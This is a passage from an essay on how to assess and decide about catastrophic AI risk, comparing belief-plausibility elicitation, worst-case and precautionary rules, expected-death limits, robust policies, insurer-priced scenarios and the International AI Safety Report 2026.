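*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking experts separately about the evidence for a catastrophe and the evidence against it. Lohn imagines that you have seen only three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four faces might have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 shows how much you don't know, which you can't tell from the single figure of 1/3.

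Two experts who both say "25%" may mean different things. One may have strong evidence against a catastrophe and some for it, while the other has almost no evidence either way. Lohn shows that this matters when people combine opinions. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and have no evidence either way for the rest, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If the remaining 85% and 80% are evidence against a catastrophe, one standard method gives about 4%.

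His two extra questions would take very little effort to ask. He admits that different ways of combining the answers can give different and sometimes paradoxical results, and that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable".

### Worst cases and precaution

A worst-case rule uses no probabilities. Following it means choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. If developing superintelligence could end in extinction and banning it could not, the rule leads to a ban.

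The usual objection is that the rule would give the same answer if the chance of extinction were one in a trillion. The rule's answer also depends on which possibilities people think of. A ban could end in extinction too, for example if an engineered disease spread that a more advanced AI would have helped to cure. Then both options have the same worst result, and the rule no longer favours either. To choose between them, we need probabilities to judge which is more likely to end in extinction.

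Precautionary principles are less extreme. Under the weak form, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious danger. Few people would reject this, but it doesn't settle what a government should do. The strong form forbids any activity that might be dangerous until someone has shown that it is safe. Critics reply that the precaution itself may be dangerous and hasn't been shown to be safe either.

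*Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the larger a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be to justify taking it seriously. Like Brennan, the paper answers the charge of Pascal's mugging by saying that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't trust those probabilities.

Ord and colleagues used a form of precaution that makes the required assumptions visible. They set a limit on expected deaths and calculated how unlikely a disaster had to be to stay within it. They took the world population to be 6.5 billion, so if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running CERN's collider, the chance of it destroying the Earth had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had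 justified a figure that low.

A regulator could apply the same test to an AI company. With 8 billion people and the same limit of 1,000 deaths, the risk from releasing a system would have to be below 1 in 8 million. A company whose safety argument had a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed would need to show that the risk was below 1 in 80,000 even if the argument failed. Critics can fairly say that the limit is arbitrary and that applying it strictly ignores the lives a new system might save. But the company would have to defend its assumptions in public, as Narayanan and Kapoor ask of people who want restrictions.

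### Measures that help in many futures

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, develops this approach and recommends making society more resilient. Protecting hospitals and power grids from hackers, for example, is useful whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI. They also support forecasts of nearer and better-defined events, such as changes in employment caused by AI, because forecasters can build a track record on them.

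Cosmos Institute points out that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They fund several approaches at once, start with cheap, reversible steps, and wait for observable milestones before committing more money. This is sensible when warnings come early. If AI abilities grew very quickly, a government still waiting for its next milestone might act too late.

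A rule that every policy must help even if the risk is negligible also relies on an unstated probability. Suppose one measure is worth 10 units whatever happens, while another does 5 units of harm if the danger is imaginary and is worth 1,000 if it is real. The second is better on average whenever the danger has more than about a 1.5% chance of being real, but the rule always excludes it. One of the readers made this point by asking whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. Measures that help in every future are a good place to start, and people who fear AI can support them too, but whether to go further depends on the disputed probability.

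### Writing scenarios and pricing them

All of these methods assume that someone has already described the danger. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out that AI may cause harms that nobody has imagined, which analysts who rely only on past accidents will miss. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has thought of. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios, which moves events out of the last group, and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would use the combined results, and the teams would repeat the process as they learn more.

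They take their model from American terrorism insurance. The government gave insurers a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. Nothing like it had happened, but insurers had to calculate what they would owe for damaged buildings, lost business and injured workers.

Keeping the teams independent is a good way to guard against vivid stories, because the people who invented a story will find it hard to notice when its detail misleads them. An underwriter who didn't write it can ask how many separate things have to go wrong. The detail then becomes useful, because it shows where someone could interrupt the chain of events.

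The Atlanta example supports only half of the proposal, however. The insurers had to estimate the losses if the bomb went off, but not how likely the attack was. For the losses, they could use what engineers know about explosions and contamination. An underwriter who has to price an AI takeover would face the same lack of cases and theory as any other forecaster. Insuring against extinction also makes little sense, since nobody would be left to make a claim. The method looks more promising for large but limited disasters, such as an AI system shutting down a country's payment network, where underwriters know something about the costs and perhaps about how similar failures begin.

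### Who makes the assessment

The best-known official summary of the evidence, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on a much larger and more varied group of over 100 experts, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel. According to Computer Weekly, the report says that present systems can't yet cause a loss of control, and that there isn't enough evidence to determine when or how they might. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* adds that experts' views on the likelihood vary widely.

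That is an honest description of the disagreement, but "vary widely" could mean from 0.1% to 1% or from 0.1% to 50%, and the minister in the earlier example would need to know which. Australia's Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, so she would also have to work out her own response. The advantage of this division of work is that scientists can describe the evidence without deciding how much risk other people should accept, and elected politicians can make that decision and answer for it.

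Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have argued that the study of existential risk needs more varied and democratic participation, because the small group that shaped it doesn't represent humanity. Wider participation matters more for deciding what counts as a catastrophe than for forecasting one, since it won't supply the missing evidence about superintelligence and large groups can share mistakes too. For example, people who would be content never to become posthuman wouldn't count that outcome as a catastrophe, so they could accept all of Bostrom's forecasts and still report a lower risk.
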